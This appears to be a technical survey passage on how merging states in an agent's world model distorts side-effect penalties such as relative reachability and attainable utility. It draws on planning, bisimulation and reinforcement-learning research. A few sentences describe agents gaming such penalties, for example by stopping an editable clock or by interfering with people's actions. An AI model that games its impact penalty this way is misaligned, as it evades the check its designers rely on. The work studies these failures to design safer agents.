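Without a discount, any w above 0 makes eventual repair certain. The agent can try again after each failure, and the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − w)^n, which goes to 0 as n grows. So both actions score 0, as in the optimistic model, even if only one broken vase in a million is repairable.

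With a discount of 0.99 per step, the reachability R of Intact from Broken satisfies R = 0.99(w + (1 − w)R), which gives

R = 0.99w / (1 − 0.99(1 − w)).

For w = 0.01, the averaged model gives a reachability of 0.0099/0.0199, or about 0.50. The true value is 0 from Smashed and 0.99 from Taken Apart. If the agent can't tell which state it is in, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that all the pieces are there, the correct value is about 0.01, because the first attempt either succeeds or shows that the vase is beyond repair. The averaged model's value is about fifty times too high.

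Whether pieces are missing doesn't change between attempts, so a second attempt has the same result as the first. The averaged model wrongly treats each attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success.

The merged process is no longer Markov, because the current abstract state and action don't determine the next state's probabilities. Vereecken and colleagues show this with a five-state example. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. From 2a, action a leads to state 3, and from 2b it leads to state 4. After merging 2a and 2b, action a leads from the merged state to state 3 with probability 1 if the previous action was a, and 0 if it was b. Similarly, when the vase is Broken, "reassemble" succeeds with probability 1 if the agent took it apart, and 0 if the agent smashed it or has already tried and failed. No single w is therefore right for all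 of these histories.

Here are the scores from all four models:

| Model | Take apart, no discount | Smash, no discount | Take apart, γ_r = 0.99 | Smash, γ_r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fine states | 0 | 2/3 | 0.003 | 0.663 |
| Merged, optimistic | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Merged, pessimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Merged, averaged, w = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.251 | 0.251 |

With the discount, the averaged model makes both errors. It gives smashing less than half its true score and gives taking apart about 75 times its true score.

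The value of w also depends on who produced the data. A log of careful people cleaning their vases would give a w close to 1, since nearly every broken vase in it was put back together. An agent that uses the resulting model to evaluate smashing a vase would predict that one more action almost always undoes it.

Retrying is sometimes a good way to undo an action. Some automated planning models list each action's possible outcomes without their probabilities. Planners using these models usually assume fairness, meaning that if the agent keeps repeating an action, each possible outcome keeps occurring. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies the cost of undoing actions in such models. In its example, a shopping agent is trying to get from a placed order back to an item in the cart. If the order has shipped, the agent must return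 the item at a cost of 10, then search again and add the item to the cart, at a cost of 1 each. Adding the item can fail because the product has just become unavailable, and the agent must then search again. Under fairness it eventually succeeds, but the number of attempts has no limit, so the worst-case cost is unbounded.

Of the 1,871 actions in their benchmarks, Canonaco and colleagues certified 383 as reversible at a bounded worst-case cost. For another 506, their search found only ways back that rely on retrying, and 504 of those came from a single planning domain. They suggest that an agent should consider asking a human before it takes an action without an acceptable worst-case bound. In the merged vase model, where "reassemble" may succeed or fail, this rule would make the agent ask about both smashing the vase and taking it apart, although only smashing warrants it. If the designer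 instead accepted retrying under a fairness assumption, meaning that repeated attempts eventually succeed, the agent could do both without asking. That assumption is reasonable for a product that goes in and out of stock but false for a vase with missing pieces, and the merged list of outcomes looks the same in both cases.

### Effects on the agent's behaviour

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for clearing a shelf that holds the vase. Each step reduces its reward by 0.01. Disassembling the vase and carrying the pieces away takes ten steps, and smashing it takes one. The penalty applies once, with strength β and no discount.

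- With the fine scores, taking the vase apart earns 0.90 and smashing it earns 0.99 − 2β/3. The robot takes the vase apart whenever β is above 0.135.
- With optimistic transitions, the robot smashes the vase at every β, since both scores are 0.
- With pessimistic transitions, both actions cost β/2, so the robot never takes the vase apart. It smashes the vase if β is below 1.98, and above that it leaves the shelf alone.

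When merging hides a loss, the penalty is 0, so it permits damage however high β is. When merging invents a loss, the robot may refuse to act, but it may also cause damage. A penalty protects the vase by scoring the careless action higher than the careful one, so it gives no protection when both get the same score. The merged model also doesn't protect the pieces once the vase has been taken apart. If the robot then smashes them, the true score rises from 0 to 2/3, but the merged score doesn't change because the vase stays in Broken.

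Invented loss can also make an agent interfere with other people. Suppose the baseline is the starting state, as in the sushi example, and the vase starts intact. With the fine vase model, the agent has no reason to stop someone from taking the vase apart to clean it, because that person or the agent can reassemble it. With pessimistic transitions, the agent is penalized β/2 unless it prevents the cleaning. The inaction baseline removes this incentive. But once the person has taken the vase apart, that baseline is also in Broken, so an agent that smashes the pieces gets a penalty of 0 under all three rules.

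### Spurious paths in planning

Planning researchers ran into the optimistic version of this error before relative reachability existed. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a start to a goal. Many planners first build a merged version of the problem and use its distances to guide the search in the full problem. The standard merged version uses optimistic transitions.

*The computational complexity of avoiding spurious states in state space abstraction* (Zilles and Holte, 2010) illustrates the problem with four states. One action leads from s1 to s2 and another from s3 to s4, and there are no other transitions. Merging s2 and s3 gives the abstract model a path from s1 to s4, although s4 can't be reached from s1 in the original model. An abstract state is spurious relative to a fine state s if the abstract model has a path to it from the block containing s, but no real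 path leads from s to any of its members.

Write Δ(s) for the set of fine states reachable from s, and Δ_φ(φ(s)) for the set of abstract states reachable from its block. With optimistic transitions the abstract set always contains every block that the agent can really reach, because each real path has an image in the abstract model. An abstraction has the downward path preserving property if it contains nothing else:

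φ(Δ(s)) = Δ_φ(φ(s)) for every fine state s.

The vase abstraction satisfies this equation at Intact and at Taken Apart, since the agent can reach both blocks from either state. It fails at Smashed, where the agent can actually reach only Broken but the abstract set also contains Intact. A planner that always starts with an intact vase would therefore have no spurious states. A reachability penalty, however, needs the equation to hold at every state the agent brings about, including the damaged ones, where wrongly treating the damage as reversible matters most.

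The error also does less harm in planning than in a penalty. Abstract distances can be too short but never too long, so search algorithms such as A* still find the best plan when guided by them. The planner loses time exploring routes that turn out not to exist. In a penalty the error goes uncorrected, because the agent receives the score without ever trying the way back.

Zilles and Holte prove that testing whether a given abstraction has the downward path preserving property is PSPACE-complete when the problem is described compactly by variables and actions. This makes the test as hard as deciding whether any plan exists. The test takes polynomial time if every state and transition can be listed, but states are usually merged because listing them all is infeasible. Deciding whether a suitable abstraction exists is also PSPACE-complete for abstractions that ignore some variables in a compactly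 described problem. For abstractions that merge values of the variables, it is NP-complete for any fixed number of variables above two.

Zilles and Holte also measured how severe the problem can be in Blocks World, a standard test problem in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Their version has seven blocks, four table positions and 604,800 reachable states. They ignored what was on top of blocks 1 to 4, which should have left 89,400 abstract states. The abstract model instead had 1,310,720 reachable states, 1,221,320 of them spurious. In some of the spurious states, four blocks could only be in mid-air. The false paths arise because moving block 4 normally requires that nothing is on top of it, and the merged model has lost that condition.

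Impossible states would also dilute a penalty computed on this model, because they make up 93% of its targets. If an action made half of the genuine states unreachable but left all the impossible ones reachable in the model, its penalty would be about 0.03 instead of 0.5.

Filtering can remove many spurious states without making the distances more accurate. A standard automatic method, which looks for pairs of facts that can never hold together, removed all but 1,541 of the spurious states, but the average distance to the goal over the genuine abstract states stayed at 7.10. It rose to 7.21 only when Zilles and Holte removed every spurious state, so all the false shortcuts that affected the average had survived the filter.

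Sadeqi, Holte and Zilles (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics*, tested 66 abstractions of several puzzles and planning problems. Spurious states at least doubled the size of the abstract model in 47 of them and more than doubled search time in 32. An exhaustive version of the pair filter removed every spurious state in 35 of the abstractions, but in 5 others it removed many and left the ones that shortened distances. Sadeqi and colleagues picked the abstractions by hand, partly because they contained spurious states, so these figures show how much harm is possible, not how common it is. In *Downward Path Preserving State Space Abstractions*, Zilles, Ball and Holte applied a standard method to further benchmarks, including several versions of Blocks World, the 15-puzzle and the Towers of Hanoi. None of the resulting abstractions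 had the downward path preserving property.

### Paths made of real steps

An abstract path can be spurious even if every state and every step on it is real. Fan and Holte (2015), in *The Spurious Path Problem in Abstraction*, showed this with the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3×3 grid with one blank square. Their abstractions, which made several tiles look the same as the blank, had no spurious states or single steps but did have spurious two-step paths. For example, a tile could slide from the top row to the centre and straight on to the bottom row, which in the real puzzle needs two blanks.

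False shortcuts like this matter for discounted reachability, which depends on how many steps a path has. They also made the estimated distances much less useful. When Fan and Holte blocked impossible pairs of consecutive actions, their search examined about a tenth as many states of the real puzzle in several cases. With five tiles merged into the blank, the average fell from 56,401 states to 5,913.

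The method keeps track of the previous action, which in effect splits an abstract state by how the agent got there. In the vase model, this would separate "Broken after smashing" from "Broken after taking apart" and rule out "smash, then reassemble". But if the agent smashes the vase, waits one step and then reassembles it, each pair of consecutive actions is possible for some vase, so the model allows the false path again. Tracking the last two actions would fix that case but fail if the agent waited two steps. It is more reliable to record whether all the pieces are there.

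Zilles and Holte give a condition that leads to the same conclusion. An abstraction is precondition-preserving if every action that applies to an abstract state also applies to every fine state in the block. They prove that every such abstraction has the downward path preserving property. An abstraction that ignores some variables mainly has to keep every variable that some action tests and every variable that determines the new value of a kept one. "Reassemble" tests whether the pieces are complete, so a model that meets the condition must keep that variable, which splits Broken into two states.

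This condition allows a lot of merging in some problems. In Rubik's Cube, a model can ignore all the corner pieces, because no move tests them and what happens to the edge pieces depends only on the edge pieces. In a household, nearly everything is probably tested by some action, so the condition would allow little merging. Bisimulation, a stricter condition under which all members of a block behave alike, also rules out spurious paths.

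### One undo plan for every member

The pessimistic rule requires a single action to work for all members of a block. Uniform reversibility, a notion from planning research, has a similar requirement. An action is reversible if, for each state in which the agent might take it, some sequence of further actions leads back to that state. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) introduced uniform reversibility as a stronger notion, which requires the same sequence to work for all of those states. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines it relative to a set of states S. An action a is uniformly reversible over S if there is a sequence π, called a reverse plan, such that, for every s in S where a applies, taking a and then carrying out π leads from s back to s.

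An action can be reversible without being uniformly reversible. Suppose some vases have screws and others have pegs, and the model doesn't record which. Taking either kind apart is reversible, because the agent can screw the first kind back together and peg the second. But neither repair works on both kinds, so a pessimistic model has no path back to an intact vase, and taking one apart scores 1/2. The loss is invented, since anyone who looks at the pieces can tell which repair to use.

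A weaker rule would include a transition if every member of the abstract state has some action that makes it, even if the actions differ. This removes the invented loss, but it is correct only if the agent can tell the members apart when it acts. If the agent sees only abstract states, it can't choose between screwing and pegging, and the pessimistic score is more accurate.

Uniform reversibility also fails when an action erases a difference between earlier states. Suppose an agent can press a lamp's off button whether the lamp is on or off. The lamp is off afterwards either way, so no single plan can restore both earlier states. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, use the same argument to show that a reverse plan required to work from every state can't set any fact that the original action doesn't require beforehand.

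A small model can be enough to show that an action is reversible. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) considers a truck that drives from A to B on one-way roads. To check whether the truck can always get back, a planner needs only its position and the driving actions. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, those two drives are a reverse plan, wherever the packages are. If each location has room for only one truck, the reverse plan also needs C to be free, which driving from A to B doesn't require. The action is then uniformly reversible over the states in which C is free, but not over all states. For a penalty, splitting the block by whether C is free removes the invented loss where C is free and leaves the states where C is occupied to be examined.

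The pessimistic rule is stricter than uniform reversibility in one respect. It requires a path back that works from every state in the block where the action ended up, including states the action never produces. A reverse plan has to work for every state the action started from. For example, taking an intact vase apart is uniformly reversible, with "reassemble" as the reverse plan, but the pessimistic model has no path back because the Broken block also contains Smashed.

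A path in the pessimistic model therefore guarantees that the agent can reach the target block from every state in the starting block, and the absence of a path in the optimistic model guarantees that it can't reach the target from any of them. Chrpa and colleagues use the second fact to prove irreversibility: if a model that keeps only the variables the action requires has no way back, nobody can undo the action in any state. Canonaco and colleagues extend this to action costs, using a merged model to show that the agent can't undo an action within a given budget. If the merged model contains a way back within the budget, the test is inconclusive.

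### Adding a clock

Splitting states can also make reversible actions look irreversible. In a corridor with two cells, left and right, the agent either stays where it is or moves to the other cell at each step. The model has two states, and the penalty for moving is zero because the agent can move back.

Adding a time stamp that runs from 0 to 10 gives 22 states, such as "left at time 1". The agent starts on the left at time 0 and moves right. With the inaction baseline, the penalty compares "right at time 1" with "left at time 1". From either state, the agent can reach both cells at time 2 and at every later time. The move therefore loses only one state, "left at time 1", and scores 1/22. Discounting doesn't change this score, because each later state is equally far from both.

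Whether this loss counts as invented depends on the reference model. In the time-stamped model the loss is real, since nobody can be on the left at time 1 after spending time 1 on the right. In the two-cell model nothing is lost, and that model is enough for anyone who doesn't care when they are in each cell. Somebody who had to be on the left at time 1 would need the time-stamped model.

The size of the distortion depends on the measure and the baseline. The simpler measure, 1 − R(current; baseline), gives the step the maximum penalty of 1, because the agent can never get back to "left at time 1". With the stepwise inaction baseline, relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/22 for moving right and another 1/22 for moving back, even though moving back undoes the step. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent loses two more states at every tick of the clock whatever it does, and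 after ten steps the penalty is 10/11. If the clock is a counter that the agent can edit, the agent can avoid this penalty by stopping it, just as it can in the sushi problem by stopping the diner from eating.

A model that records the full history is worse still. Suppose each state of the corridor model is the list of all the agent's choices so far, up to ten. There are 2,047 such lists. After one choice, the agent can reach 1,023 of them, including the current one, and they all begin with that choice. If the agent moves and the baseline is to stay, it loses all 1,023 states it could have reached by staying, so a step it can undo immediately scores about 0.5. The transcript of a language model agent is a state of this kind. Two different transcripts never become the same one later, so a reachability penalty computed on raw transcripts counts every departure from inaction as the loss of every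 state that inaction would have left reachable.

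## Which abstractions keep the score exact

A merging distorts the score when members of one block lead to different places, so a natural remedy is to merge only states that behave alike. "Alike" can mean several things. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the abstractions that researchers had proposed into five classes, according to what the members of a block share. From finest to coarsest, these are:

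- the same model, meaning the same rewards and the same probability of moving to each block;
- the same action values under every policy that acts alike throughout each block;
- the same optimal action values, meaning the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the same optimal action, with the same value;
- the same optimal action.

Each condition implies the next, so the classes grow down the list. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning in the merged model yields an optimal policy for the fine model under every condition except "same optimal action". That is enough for an agent that only maximizes one reward function, but not for a side-effect penalty, which also depends on what the agent could have done and didn't.

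### States with the same model

The usual name for a merging of the finest class is a bisimulation. Suppose every fine state carries a label, such as its reward or the condition of a vase. A merging is a bisimulation if any two members x and y of a block satisfy two conditions:

1. x and y carry the same label.
2. P(C|x,a) = P(C|y,a) for every action a and every block C, where P(C|x,a) = Σ_{z in C} p(z|x,a) is the probability that a leads from x into C.

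Two states in the same block may lead to different fine states, as long as each action takes them to the same blocks with the same probabilities. A block that holds both a dismantled vase and a smashed one fails this transition condition, because "reassemble" works only for the dismantled vase. When the condition holds, the averaged model's weighting of a block's members doesn't matter, because the transition probabilities it averages are equal.

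*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan) gives an algorithm that starts from any partition of the states and finds its coarsest refinement that satisfies the transition condition. It splits blocks until no action separates the members of any block. For example, suppose a vase stands on a shelf that is firm, sagging or failing. If the agent does nothing for a step, a firm shelf stays firm, a sagging shelf starts failing, and a failing shelf drops the vase. The agent can also pack the vase in a box or smash it, and both are permanent. The five fine states are Firm, Sagging, Failing, Packed and Smashed.

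If the labels show only whether the vase is on the shelf, packed or smashed, the algorithm starts with those three blocks. When the agent does nothing, Failing leads to Smashed, but Firm and Sagging lead back to the shelf block, so the algorithm gives Failing its own block. Firm and Sagging now lead to different blocks when the agent does nothing, so the algorithm separates them too, and the coarsest bisimulation merges no states.

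Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact abstractions offer no savings in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. A bisimulation can ignore the colour of a shelf if it never affects a label, but it has to keep anything that eventually does.

### Why the reachability of blocks survives

Build an abstract model with one state per block, and set its transition probability from block B to block C under action a to P(C|x,a), for any member x of B. Under a bisimulation every member gives the same number. Write R̄ for reachability in this abstract model. The claim is that

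R(x;C) = R̄(φ(x);C)

for every fine state x, every block C, and every discount γ_r up to and including 1.

To prove it, let R_n(x;C) be the best expected value of γ_r^N the agent can achieve if only arrivals within n steps count, and define R̄_n the same way for the abstract model.

1. With n = 0, R_0(x;C) is 1 if x lies in C and 0 otherwise. The abstract value is 1 if φ(x) is C and 0 otherwise, which is the same thing.
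2. Suppose the two values agree for some n at every state. If x lies in C, both values for n + 1 are 1. If not, R_{n+1}(x;C) = γ_r · max over a of Σ_z p(z|x,a) R_n(z;C). By assumption, R_n(z;C) depends only on the block of z. Grouping the sum by blocks D therefore gives γ_r · max over a of Σ_D P(D|x,a) R̄_n(D;C).
3. By the transition condition, P(D|x,a) is the abstract model's probability of moving from φ(x) to D. The expression is therefore R̄_{n+1}(φ(x);C), and the two values agree for n + 1 too.
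4. As n grows, R_n(x;C) never falls and never exceeds 1, so it converges. The limit is R(x;C), because a policy's chance of ever arriving is the limit of its chances of arriving within n steps. The same holds in the abstract model, and two sequences that agree at every n have the same limit.

It follows that an agent that sees every fine detail can't reach a block any more reliably, or any sooner, than an agent that sees only blocks. Relative reachability over blocks is computed entirely from the reachabilities of blocks, so it has the same value in both models, whether or not the blocks are weighted equally. The same induction shows that the attainable utility Q_i(x,a) depends only on φ(x) and a if the auxiliary reward is the same for all states in a block.

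### Conditions on the result

The two scores that agree both use blocks as targets, so neither counts a loss inside a block. In the two-vase room, a model that records only vase 1 is a bisimulation if the labels show only the condition of vase 1, since no action's effect on vase 1 depends on vase 2. Its score of 0 for breaking vase 2 is therefore exact, although the score over the four fine states is 2/4.

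The do-nothing action also has to satisfy the transition condition. Suppose a designer checks the condition only for "pack" and "smash", the actions the agent uses in its task. Firm, Sagging and Failing then form one valid block, and every reachability between the three blocks is correct. Now suppose the agent smashes the vase, and the baseline is the state after one step of inaction. If the shelf was firm, the baseline is a vase on a shelf, from which the agent could reach all three blocks, so the score is 2/3. If the shelf was failing, the vase would have fallen anyway, so the score is 0. The merged model gives both cases the same score, and its only error is the baseline state it predicts.

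If the bisimulation condition covers the do-nothing action, then after any number of idle steps each block has the same probability in both models. This is enough to keep the score exact when the rollouts after acting and after not acting are sampled independently. It isn't enough if a simulator reuses the same random events in both rollouts, such as the same gust of wind. Transition probabilities don't determine which outcomes occur together across the two rollouts, so bisimilar states can differ in those pairings.

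For the attainable utility score to stay exact, the auxiliary rewards must be constant within each block of merged states. Turner and colleagues' random rewards practically never are, so merging any two states is not a bisimulation for those rewards, however similar the states are otherwise.

### The coarser classes

The four coarser classes depend on a reward function. They do best when the designer applies the condition to every auxiliary reward function, so that the states in a block agree for each one.

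**Same action values under every policy.** Merging states on this basis can make the score wrong. Suppose one sealed crate contains a chipped vase, and another contains a vase that is flawless or smashed with equal probability. The auxiliary reward per step is 1 for an open crate with a flawless vase, 1/2 for a chipped one and 0 for a smashed one. Both crates are worth the same whatever the agent does, so they merge into one block, "closed", which leaves four blocks: "closed", "flawless", "chipped" and "smashed". If the agent opens the crate with the chipped vase, it loses only "closed", because it could never have reached "flawless" or "smashed" from that crate. The true undiscounted score is therefore 1/4. But a merged model that weights the crates equally gives the closed crate a 1/2 chance of leading to "chipped" and a 1/4 chance of leading to each of the others. Its score also counts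 the loss of those two 1/4 chances, which gives (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 3/8 and overstates the true loss by half.

Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) identify the general cause in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, which is that differences in rewards and futures can cancel when they are added up into a value. All the coarser classes also allow this merging, so relative reachability over blocks can fail in each of them.

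**Same optimal action values.** Attainable utility does better here because its penalty, |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|, stays exact. The merged model's value for an action is a weighted average over the states in the block, and since those states all have the same value for that action, the average is right whatever the weights.

An abstraction that merges states with equal action values for the auxiliary reward stops keeping the penalty exact once the designer adds longer rollouts. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for packing the vase, given once. In both Firm and Sagging, packing is worth 1, idling is worth γ and smashing is worth 0, so the abstraction merges the two states. Suppose the agent can also loosen a bracket, which turns Firm into Sagging and has the same effect as idling on any other shelf. If the agent loosens the bracket and then idles for two steps, the vase is smashed and worth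 0, whereas it would still be worth 1 if the agent had left the bracket alone. The merged model gives a penalty of 0, so it misses the delayed damage that the longer rollouts are meant to detect.

**Same optimal action and value.** This class also puts Failing in the same block, because packing is optimal and worth 1 in all three shelf states. The merged model still gets the value right, because no other action beats packing in any member, so none beats it when averaged over the members. A penalty that compares values V_i at the current and baseline states is then exact, provided that something other than the merged model determines which blocks those states are in. The merged model does not preserve the values of the other actions, however. The penalty for smashing the vase should be γ on a firm shelf and 0 on a failing one, where idling would have lost the vase anyway. The merged model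 gives wγ in both cases, where w is the weight of the shelves that hold for another step.

Suppose packing an intact vase is worth 1 and packing a chipped one is worth 1/2. Packing is the best action in both states, so an abstraction that merges states with the same optimal action will merge them. Chipping the vase then doesn't change the merged model's values, so the penalty is 0 even though the real loss is 1/2.

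| Members of a block share | Relative reachability over blocks | Attainable utility from state values | Attainable utility from action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Action values under every policy | Can fail | Exact if the blocks are known | Exact for one idle step |
| Optimal action values | Can fail | Exact if the blocks are known | Exact for one idle step |
| Optimal action and its value | Can fail | Exact if the blocks are known | Can fail |
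| Optimal action | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

Q-learning, which updates action values from experience, converges to correct values in the first three classes, according to Walsh and colleagues. In the "same optimal action and value" class, it may not converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed during learning. The action with the highest learned value is still the right one, which is all a task agent needs, but an attainable-utility penalty uses the values themselves.

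Bisimulation is sufficient for exact block reachability but not necessary. Suppose a robot can put a vase in the left or the right cupboard, and has a third button that always chooses left in one room and chooses at random in another. Bisimulation separates the two rooms because the button behaves differently. But the robot can reach whichever cupboard it chooses with probability 1 from both rooms, so merging them would not change these reachabilities. *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a more intricate example of two states that are not bisimilar even though the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching any set of targets are the same from both. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) calls the usual bisimulations arguably too fine for simple reachability questions.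 The advantage of the usual bisimulations is that a designer can check them one step at a time, without first computing the reachabilities.

### Renamed actions and programs

The model that counts broken vases in the two-vase room got every path between blocks right, but it is not a bisimulation. When only vase 1 is broken, "break vase 2" leads to "both broken", but when only vase 2 is broken, it changes nothing. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) develops a framework based on MDP homomorphisms, which allow actions to be renamed separately in each state. Here, "break vase 2" in the first state and "break vase 1" in the second both become "break the other vase". The reachability proof still holds, because the maximum over actions doesn't depend on their names. For attainable utility, the designer has to translate the action as well as the state,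 and the do-nothing action must always map to the abstract do-nothing action.

Work on action theories, which describe actions by logical formulas, goes further and lets one abstract action stand for a whole program. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) summarizes a 2017 framework that maps each high-level action to a program of low-level actions, and each high-level fact to a low-level formula. A high-level model and a low-level model match if corresponding situations agree on all the high-level facts, and each high-level action is possible exactly when its program can run, with both leading to corresponding situations. An abstraction is sound if every model of the low-level theory matches some model of the high-level theory, and complete if every high-level model matches some low-level one. The distinction matters when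 the theories leave facts open, such as whether a door is locked, so that each has many models.

A sound high-level theory never implies that the agent can undo a side effect that is irreversible in the low-level theory. For example, if it implies that the agent can restore the vase by some sequence of actions, then the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out that sequence restores it. But this guarantee covers only the low-level programs that the mapping assigns to high-level actions, so a robot whose low-level actions include throwing things can do damage that no high-level action describes. Soundness also doesn't preserve discounted reachability, since one high-level step may take twenty low-level steps.

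Banihashemi and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write abstract planning domains for a stated purpose, such as booking a room without regard to its view. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a parameter, such as the view, but made more when it had to combine actions or sequences of actions. Human experts and a plan validator checked the output, but no one proved it sound. GPT-4o was also better at abstracting actions than at abstracting the facts that go with them, and an impact score depends on those facts.

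Zhang and colleagues show that a bisimulation is a special case of a coalgebra homomorphism, a map between two systems that preserves what each state outputs and where it goes in one step. They can therefore prove transfer results once for many quantities with a one-step definition, including safety conditions, value functions and measures of distance between states. If every abstract state contains at least one fine state, a safety condition that passes its one-step check in the abstract model also passes in the fine model. This requirement excludes impossible states, like the Blocks World positions with blocks in mid-air. Their worked examples of value functions fix a policy, whereas reachability takes the best policy, so the induction above has to include the maximum.

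Predicting the next observation is a weaker requirement than preserving the model. Suppose the observation shows only whether the vase is on the shelf, packed or smashed. Firm and Sagging then look the same, now and after any single action. A learned world model that merges them could predict every next observation correctly but could not tell which shelf will drop the vase two steps later.

### Machine-checked proofs

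*Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs, written in Isabelle/HOL, for a method that simplifies a Markov chain, which is a model with transition probabilities but no choice of action. The method takes a set of states that are not goals and replaces the paths through them with single transitions of the same total probability. Hartmanns and Modderman proved that the result is again a Markov chain, with the same probability of reaching the goal and the same expected reward collected on the way. They also proved that simplifying over a small set and then a larger one gives the same result as starting with the larger one. The part about probabilities already had pen-and-paper proofs. The most laborious part was showing that the infinite sums over paths converge, a problem that the fourth step of the block proof avoids by using a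 sequence that never decreases and never exceeds 1.

An MDP becomes a Markov chain once the policy is fixed, so these theorems apply to reachability under a given policy. R(x;C), however, is the best value over all policies. In a finite model, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state attains this value, and there are finitely many such policies. The shelf example has five states and three actions, so it has 3^5 = 243 of them. Checking each one separately would work there, but the number grows far too quickly to do this for larger models. Path abstraction also bypasses states instead of merging them, and a bypassed state can no longer serve as a target.

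### Exact scores of zero

The proof that block reachability is preserved doesn't use the labels, which only determine how fine the blocks are. If all states carry the same label, the coarsest bisimulation has a single block, and every score is exactly 0. *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability* (2015) makes the dependence on labels explicit by defining bisimulation on Markov chains relative to a chosen subset of the basic facts that hold in each state.

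People who minimize a model to save computation usually use the task reward as the label. Suppose a robot moves along five cells and earns a reward for each step it spends in cell 5. In cell 3 it can shove a vase off a table, which breaks the vase but doesn't affect the robot's movement. There are ten fine states, five positions with the vase intact and five with it broken. Shoving the vase makes half of them unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty over fine states is 1/2. Starting from the task reward, the minimization algorithm separates the five positions and then stops, because no action's effect on position or reward depends on the vase. The minimized model has five states, and in it the penalty for the shove is 0. A verifier could correctly prove that the robot's impact never exceeds 0 in this model, whatever policy the robot follows.

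A task-minimized model keeps the damage that affects future task reward, which the agent already has a reason to avoid. It would keep the vase if the vase blocked the robot's way, but it drops the damage that only the penalty would discourage. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, note that most research on side effects concerns those that do not stop the agent from completing its task, which are also harder to identify at design time.

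Walsh and colleagues give an example of how much a task-driven method can discard, although their aim was faster learning. Their grid world has four variables: the agent's X and Y coordinates, a Color and a Counter. Separate actions raise Color and Counter by 1, and the negative reward for raising Color depends on its current value. Their algorithm solves some sample worlds, finds the variables that matter in any of them, and ignores the rest in new worlds. When it grouped states by whether they had the same optimal action values, it kept X, Y and Color. Grouping by the same optimal action and value kept X and Y, and grouping by the same optimal action kept only X.

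None of these models keeps Counter, although the agent can change it at any time. A bisimulation labelled with the task reward would drop it too, since no reward or movement depends on it. In this world Counter returns to 0 after its highest value, so the agent can undo any change. If Counter could only go up, say because it counted broken vases, all three methods would still ignore it for the same reason.

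Saisubramanian and colleagues argue in their survey that the same gap occurs in deployed systems. A designer includes what the task requires, and the agent acts optimally under its model but causes harm outside it. For example, driving fast through puddles is optimal for a car that minimizes travel time if its model omits the people it splashes. They say that the attainable-utility and future-task methods assume a state representation sufficient for calculating the deviation, so these methods don't directly apply when the representation doesn't match the environment.

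*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) tests the effect of leaving features out of an agent's state. In one test, an agent pushes a box across a 15 × 15 grid as quickly as possible. Pushing it over one type of surface carries a penalty of 10 and over another a penalty of 5, but the agent doesn't know this at the start. It learns the penalties from human feedback or by exploring, then replans to avoid them, within a limit on how much task performance it may give up. When the agent's state included the type of surface, asking a human 500 randomly chosen questions was enough to reduce the damage considerably.

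Leaving the surface type out of the box-pushing agent's state, since the task doesn't depend on it, made the agent worse at avoiding damage. The feedback became contradictory because pushing the box was harmful on some occasions and harmless on others. For example, if a quarter of the sampled cells carry a penalty of 10, another quarter a penalty of 5, and the rest none, the best single prediction for pushing the box is 3.75 everywhere. This gives the agent a reason to push the box less, but no reason to steer around the rug. A driving agent also performed worse when puddles and pedestrians were removed from its state, leaving only its speed for learning.

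The same experiments included a modified form of relative reachability that uses a model of the side effects to compute the deviation. It did poorly with a learned model but much better with a perfect one, sometimes nearly matching an agent that knew every penalty in advance. In these tests, then, the weak point was the learned model, not the penalty formula.

More feedback can't fix a missing feature. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses several kinds of human feedback to learn a penalty for side effects caused by an incomplete reward function. That helps when the agent's states already separate harmful cases from harmless ones. In *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019), using the full model everywhere would reduce the side effects but defeat the purpose of a reduced model. The planner therefore uses the full model,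 or a more informative reduced one, only for actions that lead to the side effects, and a simple model elsewhere. Someone first has to supply the features that mark the risky states.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried changing the environment instead of the agent. A person who knows about the rug looks at sample routes from the agent and then removes the rug or moves a table. This works even if the agent's states can't represent the damage, but only where someone can rearrange the surroundings.

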